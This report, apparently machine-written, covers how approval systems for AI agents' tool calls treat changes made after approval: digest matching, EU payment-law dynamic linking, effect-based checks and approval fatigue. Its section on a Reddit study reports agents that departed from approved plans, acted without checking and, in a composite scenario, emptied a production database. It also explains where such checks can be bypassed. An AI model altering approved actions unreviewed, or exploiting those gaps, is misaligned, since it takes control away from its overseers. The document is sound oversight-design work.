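# Small changes to an AI agent's action after approval: when a policy may allow them without a new review

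## Approvals, actions and what can change between them

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model carries out a task for someone by operating other software. The model only produces text, so it uses a tool, such as a company's purchasing system, by writing a structured request called a tool call. The call names the tool and supplies the values it needs, such as an item number, a quantity and a delivery address. Ordinary software reads the call, runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which goes on to its next step. An action is one operation that an agent proposes to carry out through a tool call, including all its details. The action's effect is whatever changes in the world when the tool runs.

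Many tool calls run without review. Others wait for an approval, a decision by an authorised person or reviewer that a particular action may run. The wait can last seconds or days, and in that time a price may change, an item may sell out, or a colleague may edit the file that the agent was about to change. The action that now fits the circumstances may then differ slightly from the approved one, and any such difference is an amendment. An organisation can require fresh review, in which the approver makes a new decision about the altered action. It can also set a rule in advance that allows some amendments within stated limits. An amendment allowed under such a rule is a bounded amendment.

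### Why some calls wait

The usual reason for making a call wait for approval is that its effect is large or hard to undo. Pan and Hou (2026) sort tools on this basis in *Agent-First Tool APIs*. Read tools only look things up. Write tools change records within the caller's own area, and commit tools have effects that are irreversible or reach beyond that area, such as publishing something to every shop in a chain. The one commercial work-order system they describe has 45 read tools, 24 write tools and 16 commit tools. Twenty of these 85 tools require approval.

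The system also scores each call for risk as it arrives. The score starts at a level the developer gives the tool, from 0 (low) to 3 (critical). It rises by one level if the action touches more than ten records, by another if it handles a batch of more than five items, and by another if nobody can undo the action. It falls by one if the action touches a single record. A final score of 2 or more sends the call to an approver. The values inside a call therefore affect whether anyone reviews it. For example, if an agent changes a batch from five items to six, the score rises by one level, and a call that needed no approval may now need it.

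Other designs require approval depending on the type of tool. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a system that scans the code an agent has just written and pauses if it finds a call to a sensitive tool, such as one that writes to a database or contacts an outside service. There is little standardisation of approvals. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, recommends in its 28 July 2026 version that a human should always be able to deny a tool call, but does not require it. It also prescribes no form of interaction, so developers decide for themselves what an approval looks like.

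### What approvers can choose

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 59 academic papers, 26 security plugins and 21 agent systems in commercial or public use as of April 2026. Fifteen of the 21 systems (71%) had runtime approval, in which the agent pauses mid-task until a person decides. Only scope configuration, in which someone sets the tools, files and networks an agent can reach, was more common, at 16 systems. The paper argues for more human involvement in agent security, and it relies on public documentation, engineering blogs and incident reports. Its counts show which systems offer an approval step, but not how often or how carefully people use it.

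In most of these systems, the approver reviews one command or call at a time. Some systems group related calls into a batch, and a few request approval for a whole plan. Devin, a coding agent, requests approval for its plan and later for the finished code. Approving a plan means accepting many actions whose details do not yet exist, so there is much less to compare the eventual actions with.

Approval prompts also differ in the choices they offer. The simplest has two buttons, allow and deny, and the answer applies once. The most common version also lets the user choose "always allow", which stops future prompts for that kind of request, or grant permission for the rest of the session. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the approver edit the action's values before approving it. Some prompts show the full command and explain the risk, while others ask "Allow this action?" and show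 almost nothing else. This matters for amendments because a change is material if it bears on whether the approver would have approved, which is hard to judge when the approver saw no details.

Remembering past approvals is popular because repeated prompts wear people down. A single request to reorganise some code can produce dozens of prompts, which Wang and colleagues compare to the browser security warnings that most users clicked through without reading. They also cite Anthropic, the developer of the coding agent Claude Code, which reported that letting actions run without prompts inside a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer, cut prompts by 84%. A policy that requires a new review for every trivial change adds more prompts.

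### What the approval record holds

While a call awaits approval, the system has to preserve the details under review. The approval record stores what was approved, who approved it, for how long and for how many uses. Pan and Hou's system first stores a snapshot of the tool's name, its parameters, the risk assessment and the "resolved entities". It then sends a request to the designated approver and suspends the call, leaving the agent free to work on other things. After approval, it reloads the snapshot and resumes the call from where it stopped, using the stored parameters.

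An employee may ask for a repair at "the downtown branch", and more than one shop may fit that description. The software works out which shop the phrase refers to and stores that shop's identifier as the resolved entity. If the record held only the phrase, the approver would in effect be approving whichever shop the phrase referred to when the action ran.

*SemaClaw* (2026), a design for personal agents, stores the agent's reason for the call along with the tool name and the values. The reason could later help someone judge whether an altered action still serves the same purpose, although the agent wrote it and the approver may not have checked it. The number of times an approval can be used has to be handled separately. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) proposes a system, EffectMatch, in which an approval permits one execution and presenting it again does not permit another. An agent that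 repeats a purchase call after a dropped connection should therefore not be able to buy everything twice.

### The purchase order

The rest of this report uses one example. A purchasing manager approves an agent's proposal to order 20 laptops of a named model from a named supplier at €900 each, or €18,000 in total. The supplier is to deliver them to the company's Lyon office by 12 June, and the company is to pay into the bank account it has on file for the supplier. The table lists seven changes that could happen before the order goes out, each considered separately.

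| Detail | Approved order | Order about to run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 20 laptops | 19 laptops | €17,100 |
| Unit price | €900 | €915 | €18,300 |
| Model | the named model | a newer model at the same price | €18,000 |
| Delivery address | Lyon office | another address | €18,000 |
| Bank account | the account on file | a new account | €18,000 |
| Charges | laptops only | an added courier charge | €18,000 plus the charge |
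| Number of orders | one | two, which together make up the 20 laptops | €18,000 |

The change in the total is a poor measure of how much the company could lose. The price rise costs it €300, or 1.7% of the order. Changing the bank account does not affect the total but may send all €18,000 to a stranger. A rule based only on the total would block the price rise and allow the new account.

### Where the change comes from

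Sometimes the agent changes the action after approval. For example, if the approved model has sold out, the agent might substitute the newer one because its task was to equip 20 people. The agent may be right, or it may have misread the catalogue. Either way, it is about to send values that differ from the ones the manager approved.

Sometimes the approver makes the change. For example, the manager might correct 20 laptops to 19 on the approval screen and then press "approve". The edited order then becomes the baseline, the version that any later amendment is compared with.

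The remaining possibility is that the world changes while the request stays the same. *Beyond Approved Actions* gives the example of a company that blocks a vendor after somebody has approved payment of the vendor's invoice. The payment request is unchanged, but under EffectMatch the old approval no longer authorises it, because the system ties approval to the circumstances at the time as well as to the content of the request.

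This problem could affect the laptop order in two ways. First, someone might replace the supplier's bank details in the company's files. If the order contains only the words "the account on file", its text stays the same but the money goes to a different account. A program that compares the approved and current texts, or their digests (short fingerprints computed from them), will find no difference. This is still an amendment, because a detail of the action has changed, and a record that had stored the account number would reveal it. Second, the company might block the supplier for failing an audit. The laptops, the price and the account are all exactly as the manager approved them, so there is no amendment to detect, but a reason for approving the order no longer holds. Even a good check on amendments must therefore be paired with a separate check that the circumstances behind the approval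 still hold.

### Amendments, new actions and standing permissions

An amended action replaces the approved one. If the manager approved an order for 20 laptops and the agent orders 19 under that approval, it cannot also place the order for 20. If the agent orders the 20 laptops and then 20 docking stations, the docking stations are a new action. They need their own approval, even if they are sensible and inexpensive, because the manager was never asked about them.

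Some changes are hard to classify as either an amendment or a new action. If the agent splits the purchase into two orders, one could count as an amended version of the original and the other as a new action, or the two together could count as an amendment. The courier charge could be a line on the same invoice or a separate payment to a different firm. Which rule applies depends on how the organisation describes the case, so a policy has to fix the description in advance and cannot leave it to the agent that benefits.

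A standing permission differs from both. A manager who chooses "always allow" for the purchasing tool has approved a class of future actions. There is no specific approved order to amend, so a change of bank account would be one more permitted use of the tool. Wang and colleagues observe that each such click expands the set of actions the agent may take, and that the expansion usually lasts. A bounded amendment is supposed to be narrower, since it starts from one approved action and stays close to it. Whether it is narrower in practice depends on how much change the limits allow and how often the agent can make amendments.

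### Reports of agents that left the plan

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, for accounts of agents that handled a task in a way the user had not expected. A language model classified the posts and found 4,367 that described at least one failure. Together they described 6,623 separate failures, which the paper sorts into 23 categories.

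The category closest to an unreviewed amendment is "execution deviation", in which the agent departs from the expected procedure, such as a plan that it proposed and the user accepted. This was the third-largest category, with 763 instances (11.5%). The researchers paraphrased one user's complaint as "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else." The category covers more than breaches of an approval, because it also includes skipped steps, steps out of order and departures from plans that the user accepted only by not objecting.

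Three other categories relate to the same problem. Agents took on work outside the task in 498 instances (7.5%). In 276 (4.2%), they did something consequential or hard to reverse without first checking with the user. They failed to adapt when circumstances changed, the opposite of altering too freely, in only 35 (0.5%).

To illustrate execution deviations, the researchers had a language model compose short scenarios from real posts. In one, an agent proposes to stop two kinds of notification and add a clean-up function that the user could run later. The user agrees, but the agent then runs a command that empties the whole production database. The scenario is a composite and does not document an actual incident.

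The 11.5% figure is a share of complaints, not the chance that an agent departs from an approved plan, because nobody knows how many delegated tasks the complaints came from. People also choose what to post, and the communities are mostly about programming, which is very different from handling purchase orders. On a test sample of 95 posts, the classifier's labels were nearly always right (average precision 0.95), but it missed about a third of the failures that human readers found (average recall 0.66). Mittal and colleagues built the collection to find kinds of failure, and their test showed that it could not also measure how often those failures happen. They showed scenarios to 73 experienced users and asked which failures they had met, and the resulting ranking had almost no correlation with the ranking on Reddit (0.03).

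Complaints are also a biased sample of amendments, because they leave out changes that the user was content with or never noticed, such as the substitution of an equivalent item. The survey gives some reason to worry about the unnoticed changes, since participants tended to rate the failures they thought hardest to notice as the most serious, and acting without checking was among them. The study is good evidence that agents depart from agreed plans without review and that users object. It does not show what share of unreviewed changes do harm, which is the figure a policy author would most like to have.

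The purchasing manager's company could send all seven alterations back to her and accept the delay and extra prompts, or it could give the agent a standing permission and stop checking its orders. For a policy between the two, the company has to decide which differences between the approved order and the order about to run may pass without a new review. It also needs a reason for allowing each one that would still hold if the difference were a changed bank account.

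## The rule that any change ends the approval

Under the strictest rule, an approval lapses if the order about to run differs from the approved one in any detail, and the agent has to ask again. A changed bank account and a €15 price rise are treated the same, so the company doesn't have to decide which differences matter. Software can apply the rule in a fraction of a second, and European payment law contains a version of it. The drawback is extra requests for approval, and most of the disagreement about the rule is over how much of a burden they are.

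### How the check works

The usual method compares digests rather than the orders themselves:

1. Software rewrites the proposed action in a standard form.
2. It computes a digest of that text.
3. When the approver says yes, it stores the digest in the approval record.
4. Just before execution, it puts the action about to run into the same standard form and computes the digest again.
5. If the two digests match, the action runs and uses up the approval. If they differ at all, the software refuses, and the agent has to submit a new request.

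The standard form keeps differences in formatting from counting as changes. Agents usually write tool calls in JSON, a text format that pairs field names with values. One version of the laptop order might contain `{"quantity": 20, "unit_price": 900}` and another `{"unit_price": 900.00, "quantity": 20}`. Both describe the same purchase, but a program comparing them character by character would find them different. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) uses a published standard called the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, which puts the field names in a fixed order, removes optional spaces and writes each number in only one way. Both versions then become `{"quantity":20,"unit_price":900}`.

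The digest comes from SHA-256, a function that turns text of any length into a 256-bit number. If Δ is the full description of the action, the digest is h = SHA-256(JCS(Δ)), where JCS is the rewriting step. The same text always gives the same digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. Changing the price from 900 to either 901 or 9,000 produces a digest that bears no resemblance to the old one, so comparing digests doesn't show how large the change was. A company that wants to allow €915 and stop €9,000 has to store the price itself and compare the numbers.

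Some false alarms remain because the standard form makes layout uniform but does not account for meaning. It keeps list items in their original sequence, so an order for laptops and docking stations has a different digest from one for docking stations and laptops. An order that gives the Lyon office's street address will not match one that gives the office's name. Developers can avoid many of these false alarms by storing identifiers instead of wording, as Pan and Hou's system does for the shop an employee mentions.

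Even this rule depends on a person deciding in advance what goes into Δ, because any detail left out can change without ending the approval. Kodathala and colleagues include the tool, all its values and the context of the call, such as the person it is for and the session it belongs to. They leave out the agent's explanation, so an agent can reword its reasons without losing the approval. Their context includes the time of the call, which is harmless because their gateway, like Pan and Hou's system, runs the stored copy. A system that rebuilt the description before execution would have to leave the time out, or no order would ever match.

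If the system runs the stored copy, the agent cannot change the order, but an order at €900 may fail if the supplier now charges €915. This approach is harder to use on web pages, which can change between the approval and the click. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a browser agent that reads the recipient and amount from the form it is about to submit, and checks the action against the approval again at the moment of sending. In a test of 24 scenarios, it blocked none of the legitimate tasks, although the agents completed only 78% of those tasks. The test was too small to show how often the check would block legitimate changes.

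Many existing systems do not match this closely. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten agent runtimes, the software that carries out an agent's tool calls. Of the eight they could measure on this point, four could run an action that differed from the one approved. In their scripted trials, the gateway stopped every such substitution. No human approvers took part, so the trials tested the matching but not the quality of the approval decisions.

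### The precedent in payment law

Before AI agents existed, payment regulators faced a similar problem: somebody could alter the amount or recipient of a payment after the customer approved it but before the bank received it. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) addresses this through strong customer authentication. Payers prove who they are with at least two of three things: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone), and a physical trait (such as a fingerprint). This produces an authentication code that the bank or other payment provider may accept only once.

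Article 5 ties the code to the payment, a requirement known as dynamic linking. The provider must tell the payer the amount and the payee. The code must be specific to both, and the provider may accept only a code that matches the original amount and payee. "Any change to the amount or the payee" invalidates the code. The European Commission (2018) leaves the choice of technology to providers, and one of the regulation's recitals lets them build the code from one-time passwords, digital signatures or other cryptographic methods.

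Kodathala and colleagues take dynamic linking as their template, but they extend it from two details, the amount and the payee, to the whole action. Suppose the company ordering laptops authenticates a payment of €18,000 to the supplier. Under dynamic linking, the code is void if the total rises to €18,300, but it stays valid if the order changes to a newer model at the same price or a different delivery address. The payment rule protects the company from paying the wrong sum or the wrong party, but not from buying the wrong thing or sending it to the wrong place.

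Batch payments loosen the link further. The code for a batch must be specific to the total and to the specified payees. This requirement prompted a question to the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU's banking regulator, because one batch file can hold thousands of account numbers. On the wording of Article 5 alone, moving €1,000 from one payee to another within the batch would change neither the total nor the list of payees.

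Under the regulation, providers may also skip authentication for some payments, including those to someone on the payer's list of trusted payees and later payments in a series with the same amount and payee. Article 17 covers companies that use dedicated payment processes, if the authorities are satisfied that these are at least as secure, so the laptop company's bank might not need a code at all. None of these exemptions keeps an existing code valid after a change. A payer who amends the trusted list or the series has to authenticate again.

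### When the final amount is not yet known

The European Banking Authority's *Dynamic linking* includes a question from the European Banking Federation, an industry association, and the authority's reply. The federation asked for more flexibility, and its main example was online grocery shopping. A customer authenticates a provisional sum, and the shop picks and weighs the goods later, perhaps at 4am, replacing items that are out of stock. The final sum may be higher or lower, and by then the customer has left the website. A second authentication would delay the order or, more likely, prevent it from being completed.

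The federation read Article 5 as covering only changes made during authentication, not later ones. It argued that a second authentication would add no security, because the customer had already authenticated a legitimate purchase. It saw the remaining issue as consent, and said the law already lets a payer claim a refund if the final amount exceeds what they could reasonably have expected. It also rejected two workarounds, because blocking a larger sum in advance ties up the customer's money, and charging the difference separately adds costs and puts two confusing entries on the bank statement.

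The EBA did not accept this reading. If the exact amount is known in advance, the final amount must be the same. If the exact amount is not known and the customer pays by card, a final amount at or below the agreed one can go through on the original code. For a higher amount, the provider must authenticate the payer again or decline the payment. This applies whether or not the provider has blocked the money in the meantime.

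The payer must therefore have agreed to a maximum, not just understood that the price may rise. This is sensible because the federation's security argument relies on the assumption that a later, larger sum belongs to the same honest purchase, which is what the check is supposed to establish. The first authentication cannot establish this, since it shows only that the payer agreed to one purchase at one sum.

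For card payments whose amount is unknown at approval, the law has in effect replaced exact matching with a ceiling. The EBA's exception would not cover the laptop order, because the manager knew the price when she approved it and the company is paying into a bank account, not by card. Even the cheaper order for 19 laptops, at €17,100, would need a new code.

### Regulators and payments by agents

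All these rules assume that a person is present when a payment is made. The law firm Pinsent Masons considers strong customer authentication poorly suited to agents that carry out many transactions for a consumer. The trade publication Payment Expert (2026) reported that in March 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, promised to consider "whether change or development of regulation is needed to support agentic AI payments".

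The UK government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), published in July, asks whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability need updating for such payments, but does not propose an answer. It also cites an earlier review that found strong authentication had reduced fraud but caused "burdensome frictions" for customers. The government has already committed to revoking the current authentication regulations so that the FCA can write rules based more on outcomes.

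The EU is keeping more of the existing structure. The compromise text of its new Payment Services Regulation, which the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in April, still requires strong authentication when a payer places an electronic payment order or remotely raises a spending limit. Raising a limit therefore counts as a separate decision. A briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *PSD3 and the Payment Services Regulation*, put formal adoption in 2026.

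### The case for exact matching

Exact matching needs no judgement when the order is executed. A short program can compare the two orders and give the same result every time, and the company does not have to rely on a language model to assess whether they are "basically the same". An auditor can repeat the check years later from the stored order and digest.

The rule also gives suppliers and agents no leeway. A 2% price tolerance encourages them to use the full 2%, and a rule allowing "equivalent" models leaves room for argument about what is equivalent. Under exact matching, an agent must ask for approval to change an order. Some of these questions may be unnecessary, but an unnecessary question usually does less harm than a payment to the wrong account.

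These advantages apply only to the details included in the digest. A request's effect can change even when its text stays the same. And if a reviewer carelessly approves a bad order, the approval still binds the system to it.

### What asking again costs

The case against the rule has three premises: approved actions often change, each new review takes attention, and people who get too many requests stop reading them. Some of these premises have better evidence than others.

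The first premise has the least evidence. The banking federation described changing amounts as common in groceries, travel, hospitality and shipping, but gave no figures. Nobody appears to have measured what share of AI agents' approved actions change before they run. That share largely determines how much extra work the rule creates. Suppose a proportion p of approved orders changes before running, and each new approval carries the same risk of a further change. The manager then makes 1/(1 − p) decisions per order on average. If p is 5%, she makes about one extra decision for every 19 orders, which hardly justifies a complicated amendment policy. If p is 50%, she makes two decisions per order. Slow reviews raise p, since a price has more time to change while the order waits.

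The second premise has better support, though little of it isolates the burden of a single review. In the coding task Wang and colleagues describe, the prompts keep the developer switching between the agent's work and their own. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users who let an automated check replace most prompts ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). But those users chose the setting and may have been more productive anyway.

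The third premise has the most data behind it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem "approval fatigue", and the company later reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate is weak evidence of fatigue by itself, because most prompts are for safe, routine commands, and a user who read every prompt might approve nearly as many.

Anthropic's experiment is more informative. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what, and they worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. Anthropic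 was also arguing for its own automated replacement for these prompts. It does not say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random, so testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the others in ways other than tiredness.

The decline fits the fatigue argument, but if about 83% of testers approved a dangerous command early in a session, repetition explains only part of the problem. Many of them were approving commands without reading carefully before they had much chance to get tired.

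Some users stop the prompts altogether. Anthropic found that 62% had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began in the bypass mode. This could hurt exact matching more than skimming does, because a manager who skims a repeat request still leaves a record of one specific order, which a standing permission does not.

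### Fewer and better-chosen approvals

This evidence concerns approval prompts in general, few of which are likely to be second requests for an altered action. A company could therefore keep exact matching and reduce the number of first requests instead. If the purchasing manager no longer has to approve catalogue searches and draft quotations, she can give more attention to a message saying that the laptops now cost €915. The message could show only the old and new prices, which would take seconds to read.

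Anthropic's figures give this reply some support. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they evidently engage more when a request concerns a meaningful choice. But users may reject a plan because they want the work done differently rather than because they have spotted a danger, and nobody planted dangerous plans to see how many they would catch. The low refusal rate early in the experiment also suggests that reducing the number of prompts will not be enough if the remaining ones look like routine commands.

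For the laptop company, the reply works well if changes are rare and the manager is at her desk. It helps less with the grocery customer, who is asleep at 4am and can't answer a prompt. It is also hard to apply to plans, which people seem to read more closely than single requests but which leave most details open. If the manager approves a plan to "equip 20 new staff in Lyon", software can compute a digest of that sentence, but no later purchase order will match it. Either she approves the finished order as well, which brings back the second request, or the company needs another way to decide whether the order is what she approved.

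## What has to stay the same, the request or its effect

Exact matching compares two requests, but the purchasing manager approved a purchase. It therefore triggers an unnecessary review when only the order's wording changes, and no review when the same wording comes to have a different effect.

### How a request and its effect come apart

*Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) reports that an early version of its checking software was too strict. It required an authorisation to have the same internal identifier at execution as at approval. But the program that issued authorisations could produce a new one with a different identifier and equivalent content (the same person, powers and policy). The check treated the new identifier as a security change and imposed needless restrictions. The final version compares the content instead. A laptop order could fail in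 the same way if the supplier reissued its quotation overnight with a new number but the same goods and price.

The same request can have a different effect later because many values in a tool call are references that software looks up only when the call runs. If an agent asks to email a report to "finance-team", the report goes to everyone on that mailing list when the email is sent, including an outside consultant who joined after the approval. A request to cancel every order older than 30 days will cancel different orders tomorrow than it would today.

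Missing values cause the same problem. Suppose the laptop order does not name a delivery service, so the supplier's system fills in its default. If the supplier changes that default from standard post to a courier, the company gets a charge the manager never saw, even though the order exactly matches the one she approved.

Storing identifiers instead of phrases solves only part of this problem. Pan and Hou's system does this for a shop, which works because a shop's identifier always refers to the same shop. But a mailing list keeps its identifier even when its members change, so the record would have to list the members.

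### Approving the resolved effect

*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this problem "stale consent" and proposes EffectGuard, a program that sits between the agent and its tools. It works in three steps:

1. It does a dry run of a risky action, which works out what the action would change without changing anything.
2. It shows the approver those effects and asks for approval of them.
3. Immediately before execution, it works out the effects again and checks that they all fall within the approved ones.

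For the mailing list, the approver might see twelve addresses instead of just the list's name, as in an ordinary prompt. If a thirteenth address were added after approval, the email would not be sent. If one of the twelve were removed, the email could still go out, because the third step checks only that every current address was among those approved.

The researchers tested this on 1,377 valid proposals that language models generated in four controlled settings. Approving the tool, the session or the call's arguments led to unsafe, broader effects in 7.8% of proposals. EffectGuard let none through. The paper gives a single figure for the three ordinary kinds of approval. The extra care of approving the exact arguments rather than a whole session does not help if the arguments stay the same but their meaning changes.

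The study also tested two stronger alternatives. The first looks up the references and then asks the approver about the resulting values. It worked well where it applied, but it applied to only 49.0% of cases, and it still missed unsafe effects when a stored reference later pointed to something else or a default supplied a missing value. The second, snapshot locking, ties the approval to a saved state of the system. It prevented every unsafe effect but also blocked harmless actions, while EffectGuard had an overblocking rate of 0.0%.

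That last figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the paper judges EffectGuard by nearly the same rule EffectGuard uses to block actions. EffectGuard blocks an action when it broadens the effect, and the paper counts a block as excessive only when the change was harmless and did not broaden the effect. Substituting the newer laptop would presumably count as a broader effect, since the manager never approved buying that model, so blocking it would not raise the overblocking rate even if she would have been happy with it.

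The 7.8% does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use either, because the settings were controlled and the result depended on how the tools worked. Tools that accept references whose targets can change produced substantially more opportunities for stale consent than tools that require concrete values. A company can therefore reduce the problem by redesigning its purchasing tool to require the account number, street address and delivery service in each order.

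A dry run also has to predict the effect correctly. Software can list the database rows that a command would delete, but it can't check in advance how a supplier will process an order. The supplier may add a courier charge after receiving the order.

EffectMatch, the system in *Beyond Approved Actions*, requires an action's actual changes to match the approved ones exactly, so a missing change fails as well as an extra one. In the paper's main example, someone approves changing an invoice's status to "paid". The command reports success, but an automatic database rule also inserts a notification that nobody approved. EffectMatch runs the command inside a database transaction, so the database can still undo the changes. It lists them, finds the extra notification, and reverses both the notification and the status change. On 206 public business tasks, it let every correct execution finish and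 prevented every incorrect one that the researchers tried. The method is weaker for an outside payment, because a database transaction can't undo it. EffectMatch can then only record the mismatch and stop the work that was to follow.

A company that compares effects still has to choose which details count. In the invoice example, EffectMatch compares the type of operation, the table it touched and the number of writes. An order with a new bank account would therefore match the approved one, since each adds one entry to the table of orders. EffectMatch also has a finer setting that compares the values, but somebody has to know that the account number is worth comparing.

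### The files behind an approved file

Software teams have a version of this problem when they approve a deployment, the step that puts new software or settings into service. The reviewer approves one file of commands, and the approval record holds that file's digest. But the commands load other files that determine what the deployment sets up, and those files can change without changing the digest. The same problem arises with a purchase order issued "on our standard terms" if another department can edit those terms.

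*When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) measures how often those other files change while the approved file stays the same. It covers 5,251 commits (saved sets of changes) from 20 public repositories, which store projects' files and their history. Of these, 542 changed at least one file that the approved run reads. In 296 of the 542 (54.6%), the approved file was untouched, so a check on its digest would have missed the change. These 296 commits were ordinary development work, with no attacker involved. On local copies of two repositories, Hossen also confirmed that such a check accepted edits that changed what the approved operation allowed.

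The 54.6% is a rough figure. One repository supplied 130 of the 296 commits, and without it the share drops to 43.6%. Resampling the repositories gives a 95% interval from 35.6% to 70.6%. Every repository in the sample has an approved file that calls on others, so the result does not describe software projects in general. The figure measures how often a check on one file misses a change in the files it calls on, including changes that may not have mattered. Hossen counted any change to a file's text, so a corrected comment would count even though it leaves the deployment as it was.

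The study gives two definitions that apply well beyond software. An approval is sound if its record fixes the contents of every file that the run's configuration leads it to read, and exact if the record fixes the contents of those files and no others. When a tool loads a whole folder, a sound record must also fix the list of files in that folder, or a newly added file would go undetected.

A record that fixes only the approved file is sound only if the run reads nothing else. Fixing the entire repository is always sound but rarely exact, so any unrelated edit ends the approval. Over the history Hossen studied, a standing approval tied to the exact set of files the run reads would have needed renewal at 542 commits, about one in ten. An approval tied only to the approved file would have needed renewal at 246 commits and missed the changes at the other 296.

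Computing the digests is easy, but somebody has to name the files, and people find that hard. Hossen examined 30 candidate sets by hand, corrected 12 of them and dropped 10, seven of those because the set could not be completed. Two coding agents, Codex CLI and Claude Code, then had to name the files for four tasks. In 59 of 62 runs their sets covered every file that they should have, but only 24 matched exactly, mostly because the agents included whole folders. (For one task, the folder is arguably the right answer, and counting it that way raises the 24 to 40.)

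The agents were also inconsistent. For one cloud deployment, 16 runs with the same files and instructions produced five different sets of files. Two of those runs left out all 42 files that describe what the deployment creates, but still computed a correct digest for the files they included. The tests date from June 2026, and one agent ran with its reasoning setting at "none", so current agents may do better. Even then, a checking program couldn't tell from a correct digest whether the agent had included the right files. Hossen recommends treating the agent's set as a proposal and taking the real one from a source the checker can verify, such as the deployment tool's record of what it loaded.

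### When the order's basis changes

In *Matoi*, Wang (2026) separates two questions that arise when something an order depends on changes: whether the system has to work out the action's effects again, and whether the permission still holds. In the paper's example, an agent refunds a customer $73 and sends a notice to an internal helpdesk, under a policy that caps each refund at $80.

| Change after preparation | Do the effects need working out again? | Does the permission still hold? |
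|---|---|---|
| The dashboard gets a new colour theme | No | Yes, subject to the usual checks on authority and budget |
| The refund falls to $50 | Yes | Possibly, if the original grant covers it |
| The notice would go to an outside address | Yes | No |
| The cap on refunds falls to $40 | No | No |
| A different program will carry out the steps | Perhaps not | Only if the original grant allowed the replacement |
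| The confirmation of the refund gets lost | The refund may already have happened | Not for a second refund; the system must look up what happened first |

The lowered cap shows why comparing effects is not enough. The agent would still refund $73 to the same customer, so the effect is unchanged, but the refund is now forbidden. The same would happen if the laptop company cut the manager's spending limit from €20,000 to €15,000 while her order was waiting. With the $50 refund, the system has to redo its analysis, but the permission may still hold.

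*Matoi*, a preprint with scripted tests, is meant to let a system safely reuse an earlier analysis of effects. Doing so saved only 3.49% of the total cost in one programming language and 1.79% in another. In a banking test, its rules could handle only 5 of 16 ordinary user plans. The distinction between analysis and permission is useful even if the savings are too small to matter.

Salas (2026), in *Authority at Commit Time*, proposes a rule for actions that agents prepare over hours, during which the data they rely on may change. The agent submits its proposed action with a list of everything the proposal depends on, including policies, facts and, where relevant, the version of the model that prepared it. At execution, a central service compares each item with the current version. If every item is current and the proposal passes a final check, the action goes ahead, even if other things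 in the company have changed. If a listed item has changed in a way that affects the task, the service rejects the proposal and the agent starts again from current data.

In one test, a supplier-registration process checked legal identity and tax documents separately. When the tax standard changed, the system discarded the tax result and repeated that check, but kept the legal result. It did this in all three runs. Salas wrote both the software and the scenarios, so the test shows only that the mechanism can work.

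The rule also depends on a complete list, because the service cannot detect a change in something that nobody declared. Some approval systems in everyday use record very little of this information. GitHub, where many software teams store and review code, ties approvals to the proposed code change but, according to *Guarded Commits* (2026), not to the evidence behind the decision or the version of the policy then in force.

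### What makes a change material

All of these methods require someone to decide which differences count. A change is material if it bears on whether the approver would have approved. There are two ways to test this. One is a counterfactual test of whether the approver would have decided differently if she had seen the altered action. The other is a fixed list of details, chosen in advance, for which any change counts as material.

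The counterfactual test follows the purpose of approval closely. It allows a reissued quotation number and blocks a delivery to the wrong city, without anyone having to anticipate either case. But somebody other than the manager has to apply the test, since asking her would be a new review. The approval record normally contains what she approved but not why. A design such as *SemaClaw* stores the agent's reason for making the call, not the manager's reason for approving it.

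Her past decisions are a poor substitute. Claude Code users approve the great majority of permission prompts, and most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a plainly dangerous command. A program that accurately predicted such answers would treat almost no change as material. To avoid this, the test has to be what the manager would have decided if she had read the order carefully and known the relevant facts. That is a better test, but applying it means judging what a sensible manager ought to approve rather than predicting what she would approve, and people can disagree about that judgment.

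*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) comes close to making the counterfactual test something a program can run. Developers write down the conditions that justify an action, and the system, ATR, rechecks the relevant ones when something changes. For example, an agent proposes an £80 refund under a £100 limit. The refund is justified if the customer received the goods, the goods were defective, nobody has refunded them yet, the amount is within the limit and the agent has authority to pay it.

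If the limit falls to £90, all five conditions still hold and the refund stands. Under Salas's rule, a new limit would normally send the work back, because something the work depends on has changed. If the limit falls to £50, or another worker has already paid the customer, ATR blocks the refund. If the goods turn out not to be defective, the agent has to reconsider the task. If the customer's display name changes, only the name is updated.

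ATR gave the intended answer in all 210,000 test runs, which repeated 15 scripted cases. A rule that restarts the work after any change restarted it in all 84,000 runs where the change was harmless. These results show that the program applies its conditions correctly, but not that the conditions are the right ones, because the developers used the same rules to define the correct answers.

One of the three test scenarios is a purchase, and its five conditions cover the state of the request, the approved vendor, the budget, the cap on automatic approval and the authority to buy. Lyu and colleagues designed ATR for cases where the circumstances change but the action doesn't, so a company would have to extend it to cover amendments to the action. If the laptop company applied only those five conditions to an amended order, the newer model and the new bank account would both pass.

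### What a fixed list catches and misses

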